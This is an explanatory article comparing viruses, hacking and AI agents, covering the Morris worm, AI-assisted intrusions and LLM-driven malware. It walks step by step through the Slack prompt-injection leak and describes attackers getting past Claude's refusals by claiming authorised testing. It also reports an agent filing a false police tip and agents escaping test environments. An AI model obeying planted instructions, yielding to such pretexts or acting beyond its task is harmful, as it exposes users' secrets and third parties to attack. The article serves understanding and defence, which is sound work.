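# Computer viruses, hacking and artificial intelligence as different kinds of threat

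## What are a computer virus, a hack and an AI system?

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Hacking is getting into a computer system without authorisation, and the hacker is usually a person. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program whose behaviour comes from training, so no programmer has written out what it will do in each case. All three can lead to stolen files or disabled computers, and reports on technological risk often group them together. But they work differently, starting with who chooses the steps and when.

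### Viruses, worms and other malware

Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". He had the idea in 1983, as a student at the University of Southern California, while his professor Leonard Adleman was telling a class about a malicious program on a shared computer at UCLA. In an article for the university's engineering school, Zandi (2014) reports that Cohen recalled realizing that a program that put copies of itself into other programs would spread like a disease.

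This definition does not require a virus to be harmful. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses the program it infects to save disk space, and unpacks it whenever somebody runs it. Usage has since narrowed. IEEE's *Computer viruses*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, classes viruses as one kind of malicious software, or malware, which is software written to do something its victim has not agreed to. Malware also includes Trojan horses, which hide their real function behind a useful one and need not copy themselves, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment.

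Cohen printed his simplest virus as a short outline in a made-up programming language. In plain words it works like this:

1. **Run.** Somebody starts an infected program. The virus sits at the front of the file, so the computer executes its instructions first.
2. **Find a host.** The virus picks a program file at random and reads the first line. If that line is 1234567, the mark Cohen gave to infected files, it picks again.
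3. **Copy.** It writes itself onto the front of the clean file.
4. **Carry out the payload.** It checks a condition and, if the condition holds, does its damage. In one of Cohen's variants the condition is that the year is later than 1984, and the damage is an endless loop that ties up the machine.

The original program then runs as usual, and the user notices a slight delay at most.

Cohen decided each of these steps before the virus ran. He chose the mark, the condition and the damage, and the virus picks a file at random because he instructed it to. If a virus alters its copies to make them harder to recognise, it follows a rule its author wrote. The author doesn't need to know where the virus will end up. When user B runs a program from user A that carries the virus, the virus can reach B's files without breaking in, because it runs with B's permissions.

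A worm needs no host program. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Spafford distinguishes a worm, which runs by itself and sends a full working version of itself to other machines, from a virus, which lies idle until somebody runs the program that contains it. The first programs called worms, which researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory described in 1982, did useful work across a network. People have never used the two words consistently. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO auditors for the US Congress, acknowledges the distinction but uses "virus" for the best-known worm "in deference to popular use".

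### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released that worm on 2 November 1988. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research laboratories. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the network's security was. He started the worm from a machine at MIT so that it would not be traced to Cornell.

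He gave the worm four ways into a computer. The mail program sendmail had a testing option that let a remote sender pass commands in place of an address, and many administrators left it switched on. The finger program, which people used to look up details of other users, set aside 512 bytes of memory for a request. The worm sent 536, and the extra bytes overwrote the address of the instruction the computer would run next. Many machines also kept lists of "trusted" machines whose users could log in without a password. Finally, the worm guessed passwords. It tried the account name, the account name backwards, a built-in list of 432 words, and then the system's own dictionary. According to Spafford, some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords.

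Morris meant the worm to go unnoticed, so he programmed it to check whether a machine already held a copy. An administrator could have faked a "yes", so he had the worm carry on regardless one time in seven. (In the court's account the worm duplicated itself at every seventh "yes", while Spafford says one worm in seven never checked at all.) He badly underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same machine, and they piled up. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, rose to 100. A machine of that type would normally show less than 10 at night. Princeton's main computer reached a load average of 68 and crashed.

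Morris soon saw what was happening and phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The overloaded network delayed the message by more than a day. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue worked out remedies themselves, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release.

GAO found that nobody had made an official count of the machines the Morris worm infected. The usual estimate is 6,000, or a tenth of the Internet, and Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* still gives the tenth as fact. That figure reportedly began as an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Somebody then extended it to the whole network, although the worm could infect only two makes of computer and sites differed in how many of those they had. A Harvard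 researcher who asked users over the Internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford's "less than 5%" also comes to fewer than 3,000. The lower range is more believable because it draws on more than one site, but it still comes from a rough survey.

The cost is even less certain. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association claimed $96 million, which Cornell's commission of inquiry dismissed as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". According to Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced*, most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That figure is probably too low, because two sites alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, and thousands of other machines may have needed attention.

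Morris probably did not intend the damage. The worm contained no instructions to delete or alter data, he had designed it to use little computing time, and he tried to send out the cure. Spafford, writing before any court had ruled, was more cautious. He said that the worm had no mechanism to halt its spread and that its author might have wanted to clog the network. The trial did not have to settle the point, because the Second Circuit held that the law required intent to get into the computers but not intent to cause loss. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cohen mentions that the earlier Xerox worm had also knocked out service by mistake, so software was causing unintended harm decades before people worried about AI agents.

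### Hacking

The worm gained access without authorisation, so Morris was hacking with a program. In an ordinary hack, a person stays at the keyboard throughout. The hacker finds out what software the target runs and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that can make the system do what it should not. The hacker then uses an exploit, a method or piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. Once inside, the hacker looks around before deciding what to do next. If an administrator has repaired the flaw, the hacker tries another one, or rings the help desk and pretends to be an employee who has forgotten a password.

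On 29 November 1988, within weeks of the worm, an intruder used a flaw in old versions of a file-transfer program to break into a machine on Milnet, the US military's unclassified network. Investigators traced the intruder to a machine on Arpanet, a research network, and administrators cut the links between the two networks. Other intruders entered several systems through a known security hole that autumn. GAO reports that in one case the manufacturer had not supplied the fix, and in another the site had received it but not installed it.

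The worm could not adapt the way a person does. At the University of Pennsylvania, logs showed 210 attempts in twelve hours, although none of the machines it attacked were susceptible. On computers made by Sun, the finger attack could only crash the finger program, because Morris had not written a version for Sun machines, which would have taken a few hours.

Staff at Purdue found that they could keep the worm out by creating a directory called "sh" in the folder for temporary files, where the worm needed to write a file of the same name. The code that Spafford reproduces shows that Morris had foreseen part of this. If the worm could not delete an old file called "sh", it used a different name, but Morris had not foreseen a directory. A person at the keyboard would have read the error message and typed another name.

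### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. The most familiar type is the language model, which is used in chatbots. A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe of multiplications and additions. The recipe turns a piece of text into a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, every fragment of a word).

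In training, a separate training program feeds the model a passage and checks the probability, p, that the model gave to the actual next word. The error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. In later rounds, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model.

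Developers choose an AI model's data, rewards and training method, but they do not write its behaviour and cannot look it up afterwards. The code that runs the model mostly does arithmetic on its weights. What the model will do with a given request depends on billions of weights acting together, so the code contains no line such as "refuse this" or "delete that file".

A group at MIT finished turning the Morris worm's captured program back into readable code at 5 a.m. on the Friday, about 36 hours after its release. Anyone who knew the programming language could then check whether the worm would destroy data, though the code did not show why Morris had written it. By contrast, researchers' methods for tracing what happens inside an AI model give only partial answers. Developers learn what a model does largely by testing it, and their tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to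 include.

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run it in a loop. An ordinary hand-written program gives the model a task and a description of the tools. The model produces text that names an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. This continues until the model produces text indicating that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

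Suppose an agent is asked to find out why a website is slow. It might read the server's logs, discover that the disk is full, and delete some old files to make room. Nobody listed those steps in advance, and the owner may have wanted to keep the files. If a command fails, the error message is included in the agent's next input, so it can try a different command. A directory called "sh" would probably not stop a capable agent for long, and researchers have already built experimental worms that work this way. An agent is software, like a virus, and its makers can run as many copies as they have computers for, but it chooses its steps as it works, like a hacker.

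### Threats and hazards

In computer security, a threat is a possible attack by an adversary who has both the intent and the ability to carry it out. Safety engineers speak of hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a house may burn down because an arsonist sets fire to it or because a cable behind the refrigerator has worn through, and the two causes call for different precautions. An arsonist who finds the door locked may try a window, though the prospect of prison may deter him altogether. A worn cable can't work around precautions or be deterred by punishment, but an electrician can find it and a circuit breaker can limit the damage.

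The Morris worm was partly a threat and partly a hazard. Morris planned the break-ins, which made him a threat to the sites he targeted, but the runaway copying was, as far as anyone can tell, a hazard he created by misjudging how often the worm should copy itself. AI agents are harder to classify. An agent can do harm that no person intended, as a hazard can, but it may also look for another way in when it is blocked, as an attacker would.

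## Why are AI and hacking so often taken for one another?

Popular films have put hackers and intelligent machines in the same story since 1983, which has probably shaped how people picture both. A better reason for the confusion is that in most published cases where AI played a part in a cyberattack, a person was using the AI to hack. The same event is then both an AI incident and a hacking incident.

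### *WarGames* and the first computer crime law

In the film *WarGames*, released in the United States on 3 June 1983, a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has reached a games company and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Officers at NORAD see the computer's simulated Soviet attack on their screens and take it for a real one. After the boy hangs up, the computer continues the game and begins working out the codes to launch real missiles. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself, learns that neither side can win, and finds that the same is true of nuclear war.

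In the film, the hack and the learning machine are separate problems. Closing the phone line would have kept the boy out, but the computer would still have controlled the missiles, because officials had given it that job after too many officers failed to turn their keys in a drill.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the night after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, Reagan put down his cue cards and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

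Kaplan takes the question to mean whether somebody could break into the country's most sensitive computers, and officials treated it that way. Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had worried about break-ins for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network and look through its files. Ware had also advised the film's writers. When they asked whether a military computer could really be reached by telephone, he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could do the same to the United States.

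On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984). It lists foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as those who might exploit government computers, and it defines security as protecting information useful to an adversary. These are all threats rather than hazards, and the published text, from which censors have removed at least one paragraph, has no provision for a computer that does harm without an attacker.

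The directive soon met opposition for an unrelated reason. It gave the NSA a leading role in protecting computers inside the United States, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas got Congress to override the directive.

Congress was meanwhile working on a law against hackers, prompted by real events as well as the film. In *Nervous System*, a column on the history of cybersecurity, Kalat traces the first House hearings, on 26 September 1983, to a group of teenagers called the 414s. They had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory hoping to play video games, much like the boy in the film. *Attacks on computers* (1984), a paper from the laboratory, reports six computer crime bills in the House that session.

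The law that Reagan signed in October 1984 created three federal crimes: obtaining national security secrets, obtaining personal financial records, and hacking into government computers, according to *CFAA Background*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Each applied to anyone who "knowingly accesses a computer without authorization" or who misused the access he had. Two years later Congress expanded the statute as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris for his worm.

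The 414s would probably have led to hearings without *WarGames*, so crediting the film with the law would go too far, but it did bring an old worry to a president's attention. Leaving the machine out of American computer security policy was sensible in 1983, because no computer of the time could do what the one in the film did. But it meant that the policy began with a human intruder in mind.

### Two uses of the virus comparison

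*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) combines an AI with a virus. When a virus disables computers across the world, the US military connects its defence AI, Skynet, to the network to remove the virus, which turns out to be part of Skynet. The heroes look for a central computer to blow up but find that there isn't one, because Skynet is running on millions of ordinary machines in offices and student rooms.

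People still refer to the Terminator when they discuss AI and hacking. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the newsletter article *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse* (Fisher, 2026) summed up the news as "Less Terminator, more big-tech negligence with faster tools".

Outside films, people use the comparison with viruses to support two opposite arguments. The reassuring one is that dangerous AI would be a similar nuisance. Computer viruses have been around for more than forty years and have cost a lot of money, but people have learned to live with them by repairing flaws, running antivirus software and keeping backups.

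That argument assumes that a remedy found in one place will work everywhere else. This was true of the Morris worm because its copies all followed the same instructions, but it might not be true of an agent that tries something different at each site. The argument also assumes that victims can recover what they lose. A company can restore files from a backup, but it cannot make a stolen design secret again.

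One alarming argument compares AI models to computer worms. When ILOVEYOU spread by email in 2000, and when WannaCry spread in 2017, unplugging one computer did not remove the copies on the others. An AI model is also a file, so according to this argument, nobody could switch it off once it had spread.

This assumes that a model can copy itself about as easily as a virus can, which is not true of large models today. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that anyone may download, takes up about 400 gigabytes even when compressed. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a copy would take nearly nine hours to arrive, compared with less than half a second for a five-megabyte virus. The receiving machine would also need enough memory to run the model, which an ordinary laptop lacks. Survival alone also does not make a program dangerous, since copies of old worms can linger for years on neglected machines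 without doing much.

Small models may weaken the objection about size. In October 2026, AFP reported on a study by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that small AI models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves between household devices without human help. They based their calculation on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million machines at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes. Such a worm would take days to make each copy, but no one could shut it down from a central point.

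Zhou and Freeman called their estimate rough, since it is based on one type of device and one past outbreak, and nobody outside Anthropic had verified it. A model small enough to run on a television box would presumably be much worse at hacking than the large models in data centres. So for now, the comparison with a virus best fits the least capable models.

### People who hack with AI

AI can have three roles in an attack. It is a tool when a person uses it to attack somebody, a target when a person attacks it, and an actor when it takes harmful steps that nobody ordered. One incident can involve more than one role, but identifying the roles usually shows who made the decisions.

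Using AI as a tool does not require much skill. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a case that OALABS, a malware research group, published in June 2026. A man with almost no hacking ability had installed two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner, an acquaintance of the researchers, copied the man's working folder and gave it to them. The folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions.

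The man's instructions were short and full of typing errors. He pasted in a list of addresses and wrote "recon this", telling the agent to scout them. Claude found which services on those machines were open to the Internet, looked up their known flaws, wrote exploits, copied out files and produced a report on each victim. At his request, it also ranked the victims by how much ransom he could expect. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but the man got round the refusals by claiming to be running an authorised security test.

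He broke into at least 14 companies this way, although there is no evidence that he made any money. The agents made up for his lack of hacking skill, but he was careless enough to use the same copy of Claude to tidy up his CV, which had his real name on it.

Anthropic gave the name GTG-1002 to a much more capable group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that the group was using Claude Code for espionage, and it published a report in November. According to the summary in *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* (Kozlowskyj, 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including government agencies, financial institutions, technology firms and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic said a few of the attempts succeeded.

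The operators picked the targets and built a program that passed Claude one small task after another. They told the model that it was working for a security company and testing a client's defences, and few of the tasks looked suspicious in isolation. A typical operation went as follows:

1. **Scouting.** Claude mapped the target's network and listed the services running on it.
2. **Breaking in.** It looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them.
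3. **Moving deeper.** It collected passwords and tried them on other machines in the network.
4. **Taking data.** It copied out information, sorted it by value and left backdoors, which are hidden ways to get back in.
5. **Writing up.** It recorded the stolen passwords and the systems it had examined, so that the operators could continue later.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, sending thousands of requests at the busiest times, often several a second. It said the human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, including when to go from scouting to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which data to take.

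Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. ABC Tech's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* (2025), a summary on a technology blog, mentions that Claude sometimes invented passwords and mistook public information for secrets. Checking which passwords are real uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Some outside researchers were not convinced by the percentage. The AI Incident Database lists an article on the case headlined "Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous". Only Anthropic has the full logs, and its report did not include the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same intruders.

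Even if the figure is right, it measures the model's share of the work and is little evidence of who was in control. Morris's worm carried out 100 percent of its break-ins without him once he had released it. The GTG-1002 operators let the model choose many of its own steps, which Morris could not do with his worm. But they still decided whom to attack and what to steal, so the campaign was hacking by people who used a tool for most of the labour.

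Most criminals seem to use AI for simpler jobs. In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 percent) had used AI for preparations such as writing malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to help them move around inside a network they had already entered. The figures cover only users Anthropic caught, so they may miss the most careful ones.

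### AI as a target and as an actor

An attacker can turn an AI model against its own user by planting instructions in something the model will read. This is called prompt injection, and an assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack provides a well-documented example. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed how somebody with an ordinary account in a company's Slack could steal a secret from a private channel that he could not open:

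1. **The secret.** An employee keeps a digital key, a long password for some other service, in a private channel.
2. **The bait.** The attacker posts a message in a public channel. It contains an instruction to show a link saying that the user must log in again, and to add the key to the end of the link's address.
3. **The question.** The employee asks Slack's AI assistant for the key. The assistant searches every message the employee is allowed to see, which includes both the private note and the attacker's post.
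4. **The leak.** The assistant follows the instruction and displays the link. If the employee clicks on it, the key goes to the attacker's server as part of the address.

The assistant reads the private channel with the employee's permissions, so the attacker never has to enter it. Cohen's virus spread from user A to user B in a similar way. Unlike a virus, which consists of instructions for a computer, the Slack attack was a few lines of English. A language model receives the user's question, the private note and the attacker's post as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts it should follow as instructions.

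Slack fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to access customers' data. The *Incidents Index*, an anonymous catalogue of attacks that target or use AI, still treats the case as a standard example of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is vulnerable when it can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out.

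AI systems are also targets for a conventional kind of hacking, the theft of a paid service. Running a large model is expensive, so thieves steal the passwords to other people's AI accounts and leave the owners with the bill.

An AI's actions may involve no hacking. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about unsolved murders. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about a case. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

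Anyone may use that form, so Claude did not gain unauthorised access to anything. No firewall or password would have prevented the false tip, and nobody had meant to send one. Anthropic responded by changing how it trains its models. The case does not fit the view that AI danger is a kind of hacking, though it was slightly harmful and could have wasted detectives' time.

### How often is a person behind it?

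Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, compiled the fullest public count of cyberattacks involving AI to find out how much attackers really use it. On 17 November 2026, his website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 published cases since January 2023. AI assisted a person in 197 of them (68 percent), was semi-autonomous in 67 (23 percent) and ran the attack on its own in 25 (9 percent). Miessler writes in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

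The share in which AI did some of the attacking itself has risen quickly:

| Year | Published cases | Semi-autonomous or on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Miessler grades each case by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. In the 146 cases he calls confirmed, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that AI was used and has evidence such as company logs or recovered instructions to the model. In another 110, which he calls strong, a credible security firm has inferred the use of AI, for example from comments in the code that a language model seems to have written. In the remaining 33, which he calls suspected, the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker's own boasts.

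Grading matters because some claims in this field have no clear basis. In September 2025, MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security claimed that AI powered 80 percent of ransomware attacks. *The rise of AI in cyber threats*, an article from the IT services company Advania, points out that they did not define "powered by AI" or explain how they decided that a group was using it. Other researchers called the claim laughable.

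Miessler's figures are more careful, but they still count publications. A case gets onto his list only if somebody notices the attack, finds signs of AI and decides to write about it. An AI company can see what its own customers do, but not what a criminal does with a downloaded model on his own computer. Security firms are also more likely to report on an AI that attacked by itself than on one that corrected the spelling in a fraudulent email. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers.

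A single announcement can also add several cases to the count. Eight of the 27 cases for 2024 come from just two OpenAI disclosures, in February and October, about groups using ChatGPT. Semi-autonomous attacks have probably increased, because agents able to carry them out barely existed in 2024, but nobody can tell from this list by how much.

The list also includes cases that aren't hacking in the usual sense. All five cases from 2023 involve faked voices or faces. In one, criminals reportedly imitated a girl's voice to convince her mother that they had kidnapped her, a cruel fraud that didn't require breaking into a computer.

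In the 25 attacks that AI ran "on its own", the phrase describes how much of the attack the AI carried out, and a person may still have started it. For example, *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, from Business Standard, describes a 2026 case that the security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. An AI agent got in through an unpatched flaw, found passwords and used what it had learned to attack a second server. When a login failed, it corrected its own code and got in 31 seconds later. It then encrypted more than 1,300 records and demanded payment in Bitcoin.

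Sysdig concluded that no person was directing the agent in real time, and the speed of the correction makes that believable. But the agent had set up a connection to report to its handlers every 30 minutes, and someone presumably hoped to collect the Bitcoin.

Sometimes the human role in an AI attack is easier to see. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes a hacker who sent orders to his agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found and exploited the flaws by itself, but it did so because he had told it to attack. In such reports, "autonomous" roughly means that the agent carries out an attack by itself after a person orders it.

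Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP in October 2026 that the biggest current threat from AI was human attackers using it to improve their hacking, rather than AI systems going rogue. "A malicious human being is now supercharged with AI," he said. Miessler's list would seem to support him whether or not he was right, because Miessler set out to collect attacks in which attackers used AI. That excludes damage done by an AI agent without an attacker.

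A fairer comparison needs a list that includes both. The Orca AI Incident Archive, a public database of security incidents involving AI agents, held 354 records in September 2026. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), a Japanese report on the archive's launch, reports that its compilers labelled 51 records as the use of agents as weapons, 45 as prompt injection through documents or web pages, and 25 as runaway agents. A record can have several labels. Only 127 of the 354 involved confirmed harm, because the archive also includes research and policy news.

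On those figures, cases of people using agents as weapons outnumber cases of runaway agents by about two to one. That agrees with Chandrasekaran, though the margin is smaller than Miessler's list might suggest, and neither count measures how serious the incidents were. Some compilers have begun to list the two separately. In October 2026 Paolo Passeri, who has tracked cyberattacks for years, started Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a list of agents that escape their test environment or exceed their instructions. He keeps his list of malware that people have made with AI on another page.

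## What changes when a program can learn?

People use the word "learning" for two things an AI system does. Training sets the model's weights before anyone uses it. While running, the system can also adapt, changing what it does in response to what it encounters without changing the weights. Both matter for malware, because defenders have long relied on viruses and worms being able to do only what their writers thought of beforehand.

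### Learning in training and adaptation in use

Training gives a model skills that no programmer wrote out. A model trained on many manuals, programs and error messages can often work out how to use a kind of computer its developers never had in mind. But its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and every copy of the model has the same blind spots.

A model in use adapts through the text it receives. An agent's next input includes the result of its last action, so the same weights can produce a different action. The JADEPUFFER agent, for example, corrected its code after a failed login. The change lasts only while the result remains in the agent's input, so the next run starts from scratch unless the agent or the program around it has saved notes.

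Adapting in use is easily confused with learning that changes a model's weights. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) quotes David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, on an experimental worm that researchers there built around a language model. Lie said older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, but "because this is AI powered, it can learn." The researchers used a model that anyone can download and did not alter its weights. The worm adapted in use by drawing on skills the model already had.

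A worm that adapts in use but doesn't retrain its model can do only what that model is capable of when given the right information, so testers can get some idea of its limits beforehand. If it could retrain itself, it might gain abilities that the model lacked on release.

### Malware that changes its appearance

Some malware changed itself long before language models existed. Antivirus programs used to recognise a virus mainly by its signature, a sequence of bytes that appears in every copy. Virus writers responded with polymorphic malware, which typically scrambles its main part with a new key each time it copies itself and attaches a short unscrambling routine, which it also varies. Two copies may have hardly any bytes in common, but once unscrambled they carry out the same instructions. Defenders can therefore run a suspicious file in a sealed-off environment, wait for it to unscramble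 itself, and examine the result.

A polymorphic program changes its appearance as it spreads, but it keeps the same method of attack. It applies its author's rule whatever it finds on the victim's machine.

In 2025, malware writers began to hand some of this work to language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes two programs that query a model while they run.

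Google found the first, PROMPTFLUX, in early June 2025. It is a script that sends requests over the Internet to Google's model, Gemini. A module named "Thinking Robot" requests new code that antivirus programs will not recognise, and another version requests a rewrite of the whole program every hour. But the author had switched off the function that lets "Thinking Robot" update the script, and PROMPTFLUX could not break into a device or network. Google classed it as experimental and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

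The second, PROMPTSTEAL, got further. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen, a freely available language model, for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then runs whatever Qwen returns and sends the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. It did not say how many machines APT28 reached or what the group took, so it is hard to say how well PROMPTSTEAL worked.

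Neither program adapts much. PROMPTSTEAL always sends the same requests and runs the answers without checking the results, so if a command fails, the model receives no error message and cannot try another. The author could have written the commands himself. Using a model probably helped him hide them, since an antivirus program cannot find commands that are not yet in the file. But it also added a weakness, because the program needs a working account with the company that hosts the model.

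Google's report describes a "new operational phase of AI abuse". Attackers have used such malware in real attacks, but the phrase makes the programs sound more capable than they were. Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), still described attackers' gains from AI mostly as faster scouting, deception and malware writing.

### How fast a worm spreads

A worm that really did adapt would differ from an ordinary one in both its reach and its speed. The standard model of how an ordinary worm spreads is the equation

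di/dt = K i (1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and t is time. K is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per unit of time if all the other vulnerable machines were still clean. Nearly all of them are clean at the start, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the number of infected machines doubles about every 0.69/K units of time. Later, most of the worm's attempts hit machines that are already infected, and growth levels off.

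For a worm that tries addresses at random, K is the number of addresses it tries per second multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Patching half of those machines in advance halves both the worm's speed and its final size.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is a good check on the equation because researchers measured it closely. It exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for a reply. David Moore and colleagues reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and it reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

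A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K is about 0.08 per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the equation predicts that Slammer would spread from one machine to 90 percent of them in about two and three-quarter minutes. The early growth followed the predicted curve. After about three minutes, however, the worm's traffic had filled so many connections that the copies were slowing each other down, and the rest of the outbreak took longer than predicted. The equation treats K as constant, which stops being true when a worm clogs the network or people unplug machines.

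Slammer spread too fast for anyone to patch machines during the outbreak. But Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier, and machines that already had it were safe.

### One flaw or five

Suppose 10 percent of the machines on a network have a certain flaw, and a worm can exploit only that flaw. Once administrators have patched all of those machines, the worm can no longer spread on the network.

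Now suppose there are five flaws, each present on 10 percent of the machines independently of the others. A machine has a 0.9 chance of not having a given flaw, and a 0.9^5, or 0.59, chance of having none of the five. A program that can use any of the five can therefore reach 41 percent of the machines. Patching one flaw on every machine only reduces this to 34 percent.

| Flaws still unpatched | Machines the program can reach |
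|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

The program also spreads faster. If it makes as many attempts per second as the worm that exploits one flaw, it finds a machine it can infect about four times as often, so K is about four times as large.

These figures are too pessimistic in assuming that every attempt succeeds, that the program can contact every machine, and that nobody cleans up infected ones. They also assume that the flaws occur independently, which is doubtful because a neglected machine tends to have several at once. In the extreme case, the same 10 percent of machines have all five flaws. The program then reaches only that 10 percent, but patching even four of the flaws does not reduce its reach.

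The arithmetic doesn't depend on AI. A conventional worm with five exploits would reach the same 41 percent, and Morris gave his worm four ways in. But a conventional worm's list of exploits is fixed at release, because its author had to find each flaw and write code for it. Defenders who capture the worm can read the list and fix the flaws one by one. A program that can work out attacks for itself has no such list for them to read. It can also use newly published flaws to replace the ones that administrators have patched. If they patch one a month and another appears each month, the program's reach stays at 41 percent.

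### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could do this. Their worm is the one Lie was talking about. They released the paper in June, before other scientists had reviewed it, and withheld many details that could help criminals.

The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which ran various versions of Linux and Windows and imitated servers, office computers and household devices. They planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were documented software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used in 2017, and others were mistakes such as default passwords and careless settings. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

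The model was small enough to run on one powerful graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with such a chip. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their questions to a machine that could run the model.

On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure is what one gets by dividing by 31.3.)

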